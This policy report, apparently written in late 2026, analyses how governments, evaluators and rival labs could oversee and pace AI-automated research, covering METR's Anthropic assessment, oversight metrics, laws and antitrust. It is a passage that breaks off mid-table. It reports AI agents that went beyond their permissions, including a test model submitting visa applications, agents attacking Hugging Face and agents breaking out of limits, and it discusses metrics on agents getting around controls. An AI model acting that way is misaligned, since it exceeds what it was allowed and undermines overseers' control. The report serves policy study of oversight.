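On 4 October 2026 Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, named after Trump's preferred term for AI. The other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*, the Force will assess AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what the federal government should do, relying on existing legal powers to strengthen its response to incidents.

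The Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter on 15 October 2026, and its recommendations are due 120 days later, around 12 February 2027. It commissioned a report on cyberattacks, biological risks and the control of AI models, and began planning a system for companies to report incidents. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late reporting. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force discussed no new laws or rules. Its first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

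On 5 November, the Justice Department announced its own task force to coordinate AI investigations and prosecutions and to deal with the Super Intelligence Force. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes the task force's main concern as misuse of AI by foreign states, criminals and fraudsters.

Neither body has set goals for research so far. Four months is quick for a government but slow compared with the recent growth of AI-led research at Anthropic.

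### Rivalry with China

Clayton explained the Force's priorities in an interview by saying, "The risk of not being first is high." He argued that being first would also help the US deal with the dangers, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). Trump opposes tighter rules partly because he thinks a slowdown could give Chinese companies an advantage, and AI companies make much the same argument about their competitors.

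A government can apply the same rule to every developer in its own country, so that none falls behind the others by complying, but it cannot do this to developers abroad. Governments may also fear coming second more than companies do, because a country that loses could face a rival with a stronger military as well as lower sales for its own companies.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader can maintain a safety level equal to its lead divided by its enmity with the follower. Governments can try to increase the lead by restricting a rival's chips, or to reduce enmity by improving relations, but chip restrictions may also increase enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, for example, the safety level is 0.6. If chip restrictions raise the lead to 0.4 but raise enmity to 0.8, the safety level falls to 0.5. A larger lead improves safety only if the leader uses it to take more care.

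On 25 September 2026, after Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, the US announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue. Axios reported that the next exchange was due by November. Four days after the announcement, Trump said he did not want to govern AI with Xi. A reporting channel could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would not slow anyone's research.

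In its 2024 *AI Safety Governance Framework*, China's cybersecurity standards committee warned that people could lose control of AI, which might one day copy itself, acquire resources and try to take power from them. Chinese companies have ambitions like OpenAI's. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, described a path to superintelligence whose last stage was "self-iteration", meaning AI that improves itself. Both statements predate the AI incidents of 2026, and neither covers who should direct automated AI research.

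China's government can also push companies towards particular technical choices. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips, and that the attempt ran into persistent technical problems and delayed the model.

### A plan for slowing down selectively

Fist and colleagues wrote their August 2026 report in response to the AI company employees' statement on pacing automated research. They found "pacing" too vague and proposed an if-then version, in which the government would decide in advance which kinds of automated research could cause severe harm and at what point. If a company crossed that threshold, incentives would move its chips and researchers towards safety work, defences for society or wider use of existing AI.

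Most of their 23 recommendations would prepare the government for that decision:

- Congress would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year. Its staff could work inside AI companies, and it could pay for compute for safety research there.
- CAISI would write guidelines on human oversight, on how to divide resources between capabilities and safety, and on which lines of capabilities research carry less risk.
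- Government and industry would develop ways to verify how others use their chips.
- The US would tighten chip controls and expand its power supply, while using its dialogue with China to work on shared guidelines.

The guidelines would come closer to setting the direction of research than anything the Pentagon or the Commerce Department did to Anthropic, because officials would say which research they preferred. But the guidelines would be advisory, and the report does not ask the government to commit to them yet. It also recommends new laws on disclosure and incident reporting.

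Some later government actions overlap with these proposals. The Super Intelligence Force is planning an incident-reporting system, though Fist and colleagues wanted Congress to establish one by law. They also wanted the Commerce Department to lead on frontier AI, but Trump gave the coordinating role to his intelligence chief. The September agreement with China provides a setting for the talks they recommended, if both governments choose to use it.

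### Who should be trusted with the power?

The main argument for public direction is that AI research may affect everyone, and most people can vote out a government but have no vote at any AI company. Fist and colleagues argue that only elected leaders have both the legitimacy and the power to move resources across companies, agencies and markets. Developers also say they cannot slow down alone, and a law could make their rivals slow down too.

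It is debatable how far the actions of 2026 had such a mandate. Hegseth and Lutnick used old laws in ways their drafters may not have foreseen, and Congress did not vote on either decision. Voters pressed members of Congress to curb AI or slow it down, while the president wanted to go faster.

Those cases also support the fear of abuse. The Pentagon skipped a procedure the law requires before a designation, and the appeals court called this a harmless error. Lutnick's letter gave no reason for the controls. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. A government that directed automated research could also use that research to stay in power, through the kind of AI-enabled coup Davidson and colleagues describe.

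Companies might also capture the officials who are supposed to direct them. Trump's advisers on AI include Jensen Huang, whose company, Nvidia, would sell fewer chips if the build-out slowed.

Clayton has no background in technology, and Toner and colleagues found that outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to disclose about automated research. The lack of expertise is easier to fix, but the $84 million proposed for CAISI is less than Anthropic spent on compute every two days in early 2026.

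The risk of abuse is greatest when an official can act against one company at will, as Lutnick did. The risk is smaller when a government pays for research openly, or when a law sets the same threshold for every company in advance. With a threshold, someone still has to determine whether a company has crossed it. METR needed eleven weeks to estimate how much Anthropic had sped up, even with the company's cooperation.

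## How can outsiders check what companies do with automated research?

Officials need measurements to tell whether a company has crossed a threshold, but the companies hold nearly all the data. Each company decides what to publish and how to count it. For example, Anthropic's R&D Automation Index and OpenAI's count of agent workdays measure different things, so nobody can use them to compare the two companies.

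### Oversight needed and oversight achieved

Chan and colleagues define oversight of AI R&D as understanding the process and using that understanding to control it, for instance by catching errors in agents' work. They are most concerned with the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets.

Suppose a company's agents run 1,000 experiments a month. A person ought to check 100 of them, but the staff manage only 80, leaving 20 unchecked. The agents then speed up to 5,000 experiments a month, of which 500 need checking. With better tools, the same staff can now check 200. They check two and a half times as many experiments as before, but the number that need checking and don't get it has grown from 20 to 300.

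Automation can make research easier to oversee. Agents leave detailed logs, and a company can monitor them continuously, which human staff would not accept. Researchers who no longer write code have more time for review, but they may spend it making models more capable. They also gradually lose the close knowledge of the code that helps them spot mistakes. Even a company with enough people and tools for proper oversight may skip it to save time.

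Nobody can measure the gap directly, partly because people disagree about how much oversight is enough. Chan and colleagues therefore propose a set of metrics to use in combination. These are among the main ones:

| Metric | What an outsider could learn | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI in high-stakes decisions | Whether agents are moving from execution into authorization | A manager who approves everything still counts as a human decision-maker |
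| How researchers spend their time | Whether people still check the work | Hours of review may catch few errors |
| Retrospectives on finished work | How many errors reviewers missed | Some errors never come to light |
| Subversion incidents | How often agents get around controls | A fall may mean better behaviour or worse detection |
| Lists of agents' permissions | What agents may do without asking | Agents may use few of their permissions, or all of them |
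| Headcount, use of compute, and the share of spending that goes on capital | How far machines are replacing people | Chip prices and hiring plans affect these too |

More AI involvement in important decisions might be harmless by itself, but it would be worrying if defects in AI-generated work were also rising.

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the more sensitive figures in confidence, such as those on subversion incidents and the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, and perhaps release only industry-wide totals. Outside researchers can already estimate headcount and compute from public sources, but they can learn little from those estimates about who makes the decisions.

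### A common standard for reporting

Pistillo and colleagues focus on review and decisions because companies have already handed most of the execution to AI. In their handoff paper, they ask the US government's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) to set up a task force to quickly write a minimum reporting standard. Companies would report directly to the government, through the safety reports that state laws require, or both.

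One proposed measure is the amount of compute that agents may use without human approval. It would quantify authorization, which companies now describe only in general terms. A company would have to report the total for all its agents as well as the limit for each, because a modest limit per agent could still allow a very large total. Anthropic, for example, had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. If each could use ten hours of an H100 chip a day without approval, together they could use 300,000 chip-hours a day, equivalent to 12,500 chips running around the clock.

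A spending limit also doesn't measure the quality of approvals for spending above it. Planting flawed proposals among the real ones, as Pistillo and colleagues suggest, would help assess that quality.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best test so far of how much an outsider can learn. According to Mowshowitz (thezvi) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the material METR received included data on how efficiently Anthropic trains its models, how much it spends on running agents, and which staff deserve credit for which advances. Interviews for the assessment excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information altogether.

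Lorica points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. Two Anthropic researchers spent a lot of time collecting and analysing data for the project. METR could hardly have understood the material without their help, but relying on them also made it dependent on the company it was assessing.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the team at the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. Over eleven weeks, that is about half a year's work for one person. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free tokens. Refusing payment avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still depends on the companies'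 goodwill for access.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published report, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether METR's findings depended heavily on the missing material. METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Anthropic co-founder McCandlish conceded that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argued in a statement printed by ETV Bharat that the details were commercially sensitive and could have shown other developers how to go faster, which would make the risks worse.

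METR's main conclusions remained, including its estimate that the pace had roughly doubled. Its finding that no significant bottleneck seemed likely to prevent further progress in the next 12 months also remained, but Anthropic removed the analysis behind it. METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, so without that analysis, readers cannot judge whether one more document would have changed it again.

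METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. Outsiders can still check some of that judgement by repeating the benchmark analysis for released models and by comparing METR's findings with what Anthropic tells other people. So far that comparison supports METR's judgement, since Anthropic later told investors that it had crossed its own threshold for accelerated research.

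METR's access also revealed a difference between two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two. Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher, but thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. Readers of the public version could not have known how close to two Anthropic believed the speed-up was. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

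### An earlier disagreement

METR had criticised Anthropic before, which is some evidence that it does not simply endorse what companies send it. In May 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, mainly because other evidence, including its own tests, indicated that the model could not do the research. But it found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey with coarse answer options, and had counted one missing answer as a "no".

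The review also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the chance of a large speed-up before full automation. Six months later, METR found roughly that.

METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response to its review, so an outside review can at least improve what a company publishes. But the report relied heavily on non-public evidence, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. By November, METR was telling readers which kinds of evidence were missing.

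### Evaluators with a desk in the building

An embedded evaluator works inside the company for longer and can look for material that nobody thought to send. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits.

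Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings under these terms. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories, and METR may dispute them publicly without revealing the redacted content. However, Anthropic decides whether information falls into those categories, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) identifies as a weakness. McCandlish said the November assessment was separate from this arrangement, so its heavy redactions do not show how the new terms will work.

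Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that OpenAI has promised to bring in embedded evaluators too. Before Anthropic announced its terms, Reuters had reported that both companies wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, although talks with Anthropic had since become easier.

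Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He points out that banks get whole teams with rotating staff, and that examiners have decades of experience behind them. The size of the team is probably easier to fix than its lack of legal power. A bank examiner works for a regulator that can compel a bank to produce records and change its practices, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

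Evaluators may also underestimate the agents that do a company's research if they test its model with ordinary public tools. An agent consists of a model and the software around it, and Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face notes that better software can let a weaker model beat a stronger one.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in her own name, raises a more basic objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She thinks the discussion of auditing is getting ahead of the science. An auditor compares a claim with a standard, but AI companies seldom make claims about loss of control that are precise enough to check, and researchers have no settled way to measure the risk. Cotra wants the evidence made public so that such standards can develop.

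That conflicts with McCandlish's case for redaction, because the same data that might help outsiders judge the risk might also help rivals increase it. Confidential reporting to a government would keep the data from rivals, but also from most of the researchers Cotra wants to involve. Congress could also subpoena the unredacted METR report, an idea of Piper's that Mowshowitz endorses, so that at least some elected officials would know what METR knew.

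### Which laws reach models that never leave the company

Companies cannot opt out of a law the way they can end an evaluator's access. But a law's usefulness for checking automated research depends on whether it covers unreleased models. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic's recent speed-up came from unreleased internal models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026.

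California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies' internal use of AI models. Its main duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used inside the company evades oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of that risk, normally every three months, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law protects certain employees who report serious dangers.

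Under SB 53, the public sees much less than the state does. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model, but not for a model it uses only internally. The quarterly summaries are confidential. The law does not require an outside audit, and a developer could comply without disclosing what share of its experiments are chosen by AI agents.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Lawmakers revised it to follow California's approach closely, but it gives companies only 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator.

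The EU's AI Act is less clear about internal research. Its rules for general-purpose models apply to companies that place a model on the European market. Companies with the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. An explanatory passage in the Act exempts models used purely for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others, as long as the use does not affect people's rights. A company could argue that an agent that only runs experiments fits the exemption, while a regulator could reply that the company's products depend on those experiments. The EU's voluntary code of practice asks companies to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

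A bill that US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would create a Department of Energy programme to test advanced AI. Developers would have to take part before releasing an advanced system. Because this requirement applies to release, a company could keep using an untested model for its own research.

In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The accord has no legal force, and the companies can choose their own evaluators. Still, it gives journalists and shareholders a promise to hold the companies to, and Meta is among the signatories, although it had refused to sign the European code.

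### Where to draw the line for self-improvement

A law that imposed stricter duties once AI began to improve itself would need to define that point. Developers have tried to define it in their own policies, and their definitions differ widely.

Anthropic's threshold is reached when AI causes two years of progress to happen in one. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the highest threshold if it acts as a superhuman research scientist, or if it helps produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's framework sets its threshold at AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" but gives no number. A company progressing twice as fast as before because of AI would be at Anthropic's threshold, far short of OpenAI's, and possibly over Google DeepMind's.

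METR's estimate also shows that even a precise threshold is hard to apply, because the plausible range for Anthropic includes values on both sides of two. Another difficulty is deciding what to count. METR's central estimates imply that AI raised Anthropic's pace from 1.2 to 2 times the old rate, a factor of about 1.7. By those estimates, the company has reached a factor of two only if the whole acceleration counts, rather than AI's contribution alone. Anthropic settled the matter for itself by declaring the threshold crossed, but a regulator would need to specify in the rule what counts.

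Pistillo and colleagues look at human involvement instead of speed, and consider handoff complete when agents develop their successors without people. This avoids the statistical problem, but a company could stay below that threshold indefinitely by keeping one employee to approve whatever the agents proposed. The threshold would have to come much earlier, for example when agents first approve large training runs.

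### From disclosure to a different decision

METR can inform people who might stop an experiment, such as Anthropic's directors or the trustees who choose most of them, but it cannot stop one itself. That information could matter a good deal, because directors otherwise depend on managers for it. But the known pauses of 2026 came after agents had already broken out of their limits, and no published METR assessment has yet led a company to drop a line of research.

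SB 53 could indirectly change a developer's decision because it lets California fine a developer that breaks its own published framework. If a framework required a person to approve every large training run, the state could fine the company for letting an agent approve one. The developer could avoid this by rewriting the framework, as long as it published the change and the reasons for it. The fine is also capped at $1 million per violation, which Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

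The European Commission has stronger powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it can order them to reduce a serious risk or withdraw a model from the market. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from its newest models, so the threat of losing European sales could influence which models it builds. But by the time the Commission ordered a model withdrawn, the company might already have used it to develop the next one.

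Timing is a problem for evaluators too. Anthropic finished training two more internal models around the time METR was conducting its eleven-week assessment. To affect a training run, a check has to happen before someone approves the run. An embedded evaluator might see the request for approval early enough, but would then have to persuade an executive or director to refuse it.

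## Can rival companies agree on a pace?

An executive who holds back a training run on an evaluator's advice gives rivals time to get ahead. The delay would hurt the company less if its rivals held back too, and the heads of several AI companies now say they want to slow down together. Such an agreement would be hard to keep, because each company could gain by breaking it.

### A prisoner's dilemma

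Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory, where two players would both do better by cooperating, but each does better still if only the other cooperates. Suppose two developers, A and B, decide every quarter whether to slow their automated research or race ahead. The payoffs here are invented, with A's listed first.

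| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. A therefore races whatever B does, B reasons the same way, and each gets 1 when both could have gotten 3 by slowing.

Repetition can change this. Suppose each company slows for as long as the other does, and races forever once it catches the other racing. A cheat then earns 5 for one quarter and 1 in every later quarter. If *d* is how much a company values each quarter relative to the one before, keeping the agreement pays when:

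3/(1 − *d*) ≥ 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*), which simplifies to *d* ≥ 0.5

Poor monitoring raises the minimum *d*. If B needs a year to notice, A collects the payoff of 5 four times before B responds, and *d* has to be at least 0.84. A company that expects self-improving AI to give someone a permanent lead soon will have a low *d*, because it cares less about what happens after that. An agreement is therefore easier to sustain before the companies think the race is about to end.

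Penalties work even on an impatient company. Cheating for one quarter gains 2, so if inspectors catch half of all cheats, a fine of more than 4 makes cheating unprofitable on average.

The table assumes that racing alone is the best outcome for a company. A company that fears a disaster might value racing alone at only 2, and would then slow down willingly as long as it was sure its rival was doing the same. Proof that the rival had slowed down would matter more to it than punishment for racing. The companies' public statements are more consistent with this fear than their spending is.

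### The staff letter and Amodei's essay

"Pacing the Frontier", a staff letter on pacing automated research, came out on 28 July 2026. It launched with 1,134 signatures from employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Willison gives a later count of 1,324. Pachocki, Amodei, Clark and Sutskever signed. Everyone signed as an individual, so the letter did not bind any company.

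The letter says companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for setting a pace. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) points out that the letter asks for preparation for a slowdown, not to begin one.

Anthropic's chief executive asked for more on 12 September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from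 them about the dangers, but he now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its rivals did. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress", with help from their governments. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei considers a ban on narrow uses such as making biological weapons the most feasible of these agreements, shared testing before release harder, and a speed limit on self-improvement harder still.

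### The replies

Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Musk answered, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither reply endorsed the whole plan. Hassabis also expressed support. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown and said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

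President Trump rejected the proposal. Alberto quotes him in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* as saying, "Whoever wins AI wins." The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed in September that his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* reports that they were also working on an industry standards body.

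*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a law that would include a speed limit on self-improvement. Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that he wants the law to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic has delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, to January.

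The same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The companies have moved towards common standards, but none has announced a shared pace of development.

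### Antitrust law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price fixing, without examining their effects. They judge others under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. The law firm Holland & Knight, in *AI Pacing Agreements*, warns that a court could treat a joint slowdown as a plain restriction of output and condemn it automatically. A safety justification would then probably not make the agreement legal.

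Arguments about safety can fail under the rule of reason too. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against one another on price. The engineers said cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court rejected this defence because it amounted to calling competition itself unreasonable.

Holland & Knight thinks a court would look much more favorably on companies that agree to fund safety research together, with each setting its own timetable, than on companies that agree to slow down together. But joint funding would leave every company free to race, so it would not solve the prisoner's dilemma. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research ventures some protection, but an agreement to do less research is a different kind of arrangement.

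On 18 September, four consumers filed an antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow the improvement of their products. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements and do not claim the safety concerns are fake. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's reply as an acceptance. They also cite Amodei's remark that some talks would need an antitrust waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. Similar behaviour by competitors is not illegal in itself, so the plaintiffs have to prove an agreement, and a shared opinion about pace may not be one.

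Lehane says the three companies can discuss safety without a waiver. That may be true of sharing test results but not of fixing a pace. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, argues that policymakers can already protect cooperation on safety. For example, the Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan, though this does not stop private lawsuits. In a later Lawfare article, he suggests that a coordinated pause may be both the most valuable form of cooperation and the most likely to cause antitrust trouble. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, says a US waiver would not settle the matter in Europe, where the companies have no one to ask for one.

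A law that set the pace would avoid most of this, because companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement with one another. American companies are also allowed to lobby together for such a law. The earlier paper *Coordinated Pausing* describes a range of schemes. In the loosest, public pressure persuades developers to pause. In others, developers agree on the conditions for a pause, or let one auditor test all their models and all stop if any model fails. In the strictest, the law requires both the tests and the pause.

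### How to verify a slowdown

According to Holland & Knight, Amodei suggested that companies could limit training compute, the kinds of training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI. The last limit is the most relevant to automated research and probably the hardest to check.

Inspectors can estimate how many chips a company has from sales records and electricity use. A large training run is also fairly hard to hide because it uses thousands of connected chips for weeks. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the network being trained, so that inspectors could compare it with the developer's account of the run.

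Research agents are much easier to hide because they run on the same chips as customers' requests, and a meter outside the building can't show which is running. If Anthropic had secretly moved 1% of the compute it used at the end of 2025 from customers to research, its research would have gained the equivalent of nearly 12,000 H100 chips without changing the company's total compute use.

To catch this, an inspector would need records of what the agents were doing. Embedded evaluators could read a sample and tell rivals only whether the company had complied, without revealing its methods. But in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz doubts that the evaluators now have all the access the companies promised, because the companies want to protect their trade secrets.

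A waiting period is simpler to verify. An evaluator could check the logs to see whether any research agent called the new model before the 14 days were up. A company could still cheat by labelling capabilities research as safety work, so someone would also have to read the agents' tasks.

### Developers who stay outside

An agreement among American companies would not slow anyone else. If the signatories worked at half their former pace while outsiders continued at full speed, open-weight developers, who are about four months behind, would catch up in eight months. Freedom Bunker reports Amodei's estimate that American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. At the same speeds, a gap of that size would close in one to two years.

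The calculation probably overstates how quickly outsiders would catch up, since they learn partly from the leaders' models and would have less to copy. They would also need enough chips. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and better protect American models from theft and copying. These measures would lengthen the time available for a slowdown, but they also make it harder to persuade China to join one.

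Once a developer has released a model's weights, nobody can impose a waiting period on the people who have downloaded them, so any limit has to apply before release.

### What investors would accept

Holland & Knight lists directors' duties to shareholders among the legal risks of a pacing agreement. Anthropic's directors have some protection because they must weigh the company's public purpose against profit. The commercial obstacle is larger. Anthropic's prospectus treats a slower pace as something for the whole industry to adopt.

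Anthropic still announced a six-week delay eleven days after its listing. Its shares were about 8% higher in early trading that day, though many things move a newly listed stock. The delay is a real concession if leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart, as Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says. But the company adopted a wait of only 14 days, while Amodei thinks the law should require at least 60. The difference suggests how much more caution Anthropic would accept if its rivals had to match it.

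### Would it be a cartel?

The payoff table for a joint slowdown could equally describe price fixing, where competitors all profit from keeping prices high but each is tempted to undercut the others. The public shares the gain from a slowdown if it comes from fewer accidents, but customers pay for it if it comes from companies selling their existing models for longer and spending less on new ones.

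Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but objects that Amodei's company is winning that race and should not be trusted to regulate itself. The start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam, quoted by Freedom Bunker, fears that large companies would write rules only they could afford to follow. He also asks who would control the officials in charge of stopping AI development.

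Supporters can reply that the rules would cover only frontier models, so a start-up would face no limit until it had nearly caught up. But serious challengers would meet the limit just as they began to threaten the leaders. A better safeguard is to have a public authority set the pace, with no agreement on prices or customers, and to make the companies show that they use the time for safety. Amodei wants legislation and opposes letting compliance with it shield companies from lawsuits, a position that a cartel seeking protection would be unlikely to take.

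### The cost of waiting

Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Delaying AI could therefore lead to many deaths.

About 60 million people die each year. If AI eventually prevented a third of those deaths and a slowdown put this off by a year, 20 million people who might have lived would die. Counting only lives, the slowdown would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of a catastrophe that killed all eight billion people by more than a quarter of a percentage point. If the catastrophe killed 80 million, the slowdown would have to cut the risk by more than 25 percentage points. People who disagree about the worst case will therefore disagree about the slowdown, even if they expect the same medical benefits.

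Delay may do less harm than this. Clinical trials take years however good the models are, and a limit on using AI to build better AI would still let doctors and biologists use existing systems.

Others worry that a slowdown would let less careful developers take the lead. Amodei, as quoted by the Los Angeles Times, answers that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" sacrifices little strategic advantage. This argument is most convincing while the leaders' margin is larger than the delay. A six-week delay is shorter than a six-month lead over China, but it could let Google overtake Anthropic.

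Some critics think the plan is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. thezvi complains that Amodei has not said whether he would still oppose a pause that included every relevant country.

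### What an agreement would settle about direction

A limit on pace also influences what researchers study, because it has to define which research it covers. Anthropic's 14-day wait exempts safety work. If a company finished a new frontier model every four months, a 14-day wait would bar each model from capabilities research for about 12% of the time before its successor arrived. A 60-day wait would bar it for half that time, and a 90-day wait for three-quarters. The company could still use older models for capabilities research, so its overall research would shift towards safety less than the new model's work would.

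Companies can also redirect staff. Anthropic says the delay to its next model let it move people to security and monitoring, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 issues, though that count doesn't measure how serious the issues were.

Whoever defined "safety work" would have considerable influence over the research agenda. Some safety research also improves products, so a company in a hurry would have reason to classify as much of its research as possible as safety work. OpenAI's proposed limit on superintelligence would go further than a waiting period by restricting what researchers may eventually build as well as how soon. But each company's leaders would still choose among the permitted projects, and neither proposal would make them favour a malaria vaccine over a better coding agent.

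## How could control over automated research be shared?

Proposals for sharing control over automated research would give people a say in what AI companies research, access to enough chips and good enough models to do their own research, part ownership of the companies, or a share of the profits. Getting one of these does not mean getting the others. For example, an ordinary shareholder in Anthropic who would rather have a malaria vaccine than a better coding agent cannot choose which one the company works on. A university with its own chips can run its own experiments, but it earns nothing from Claude.

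For scale, OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026.

| Proposal | What it shares | Who would govern it | Cost or size |
|---|---|---|---|
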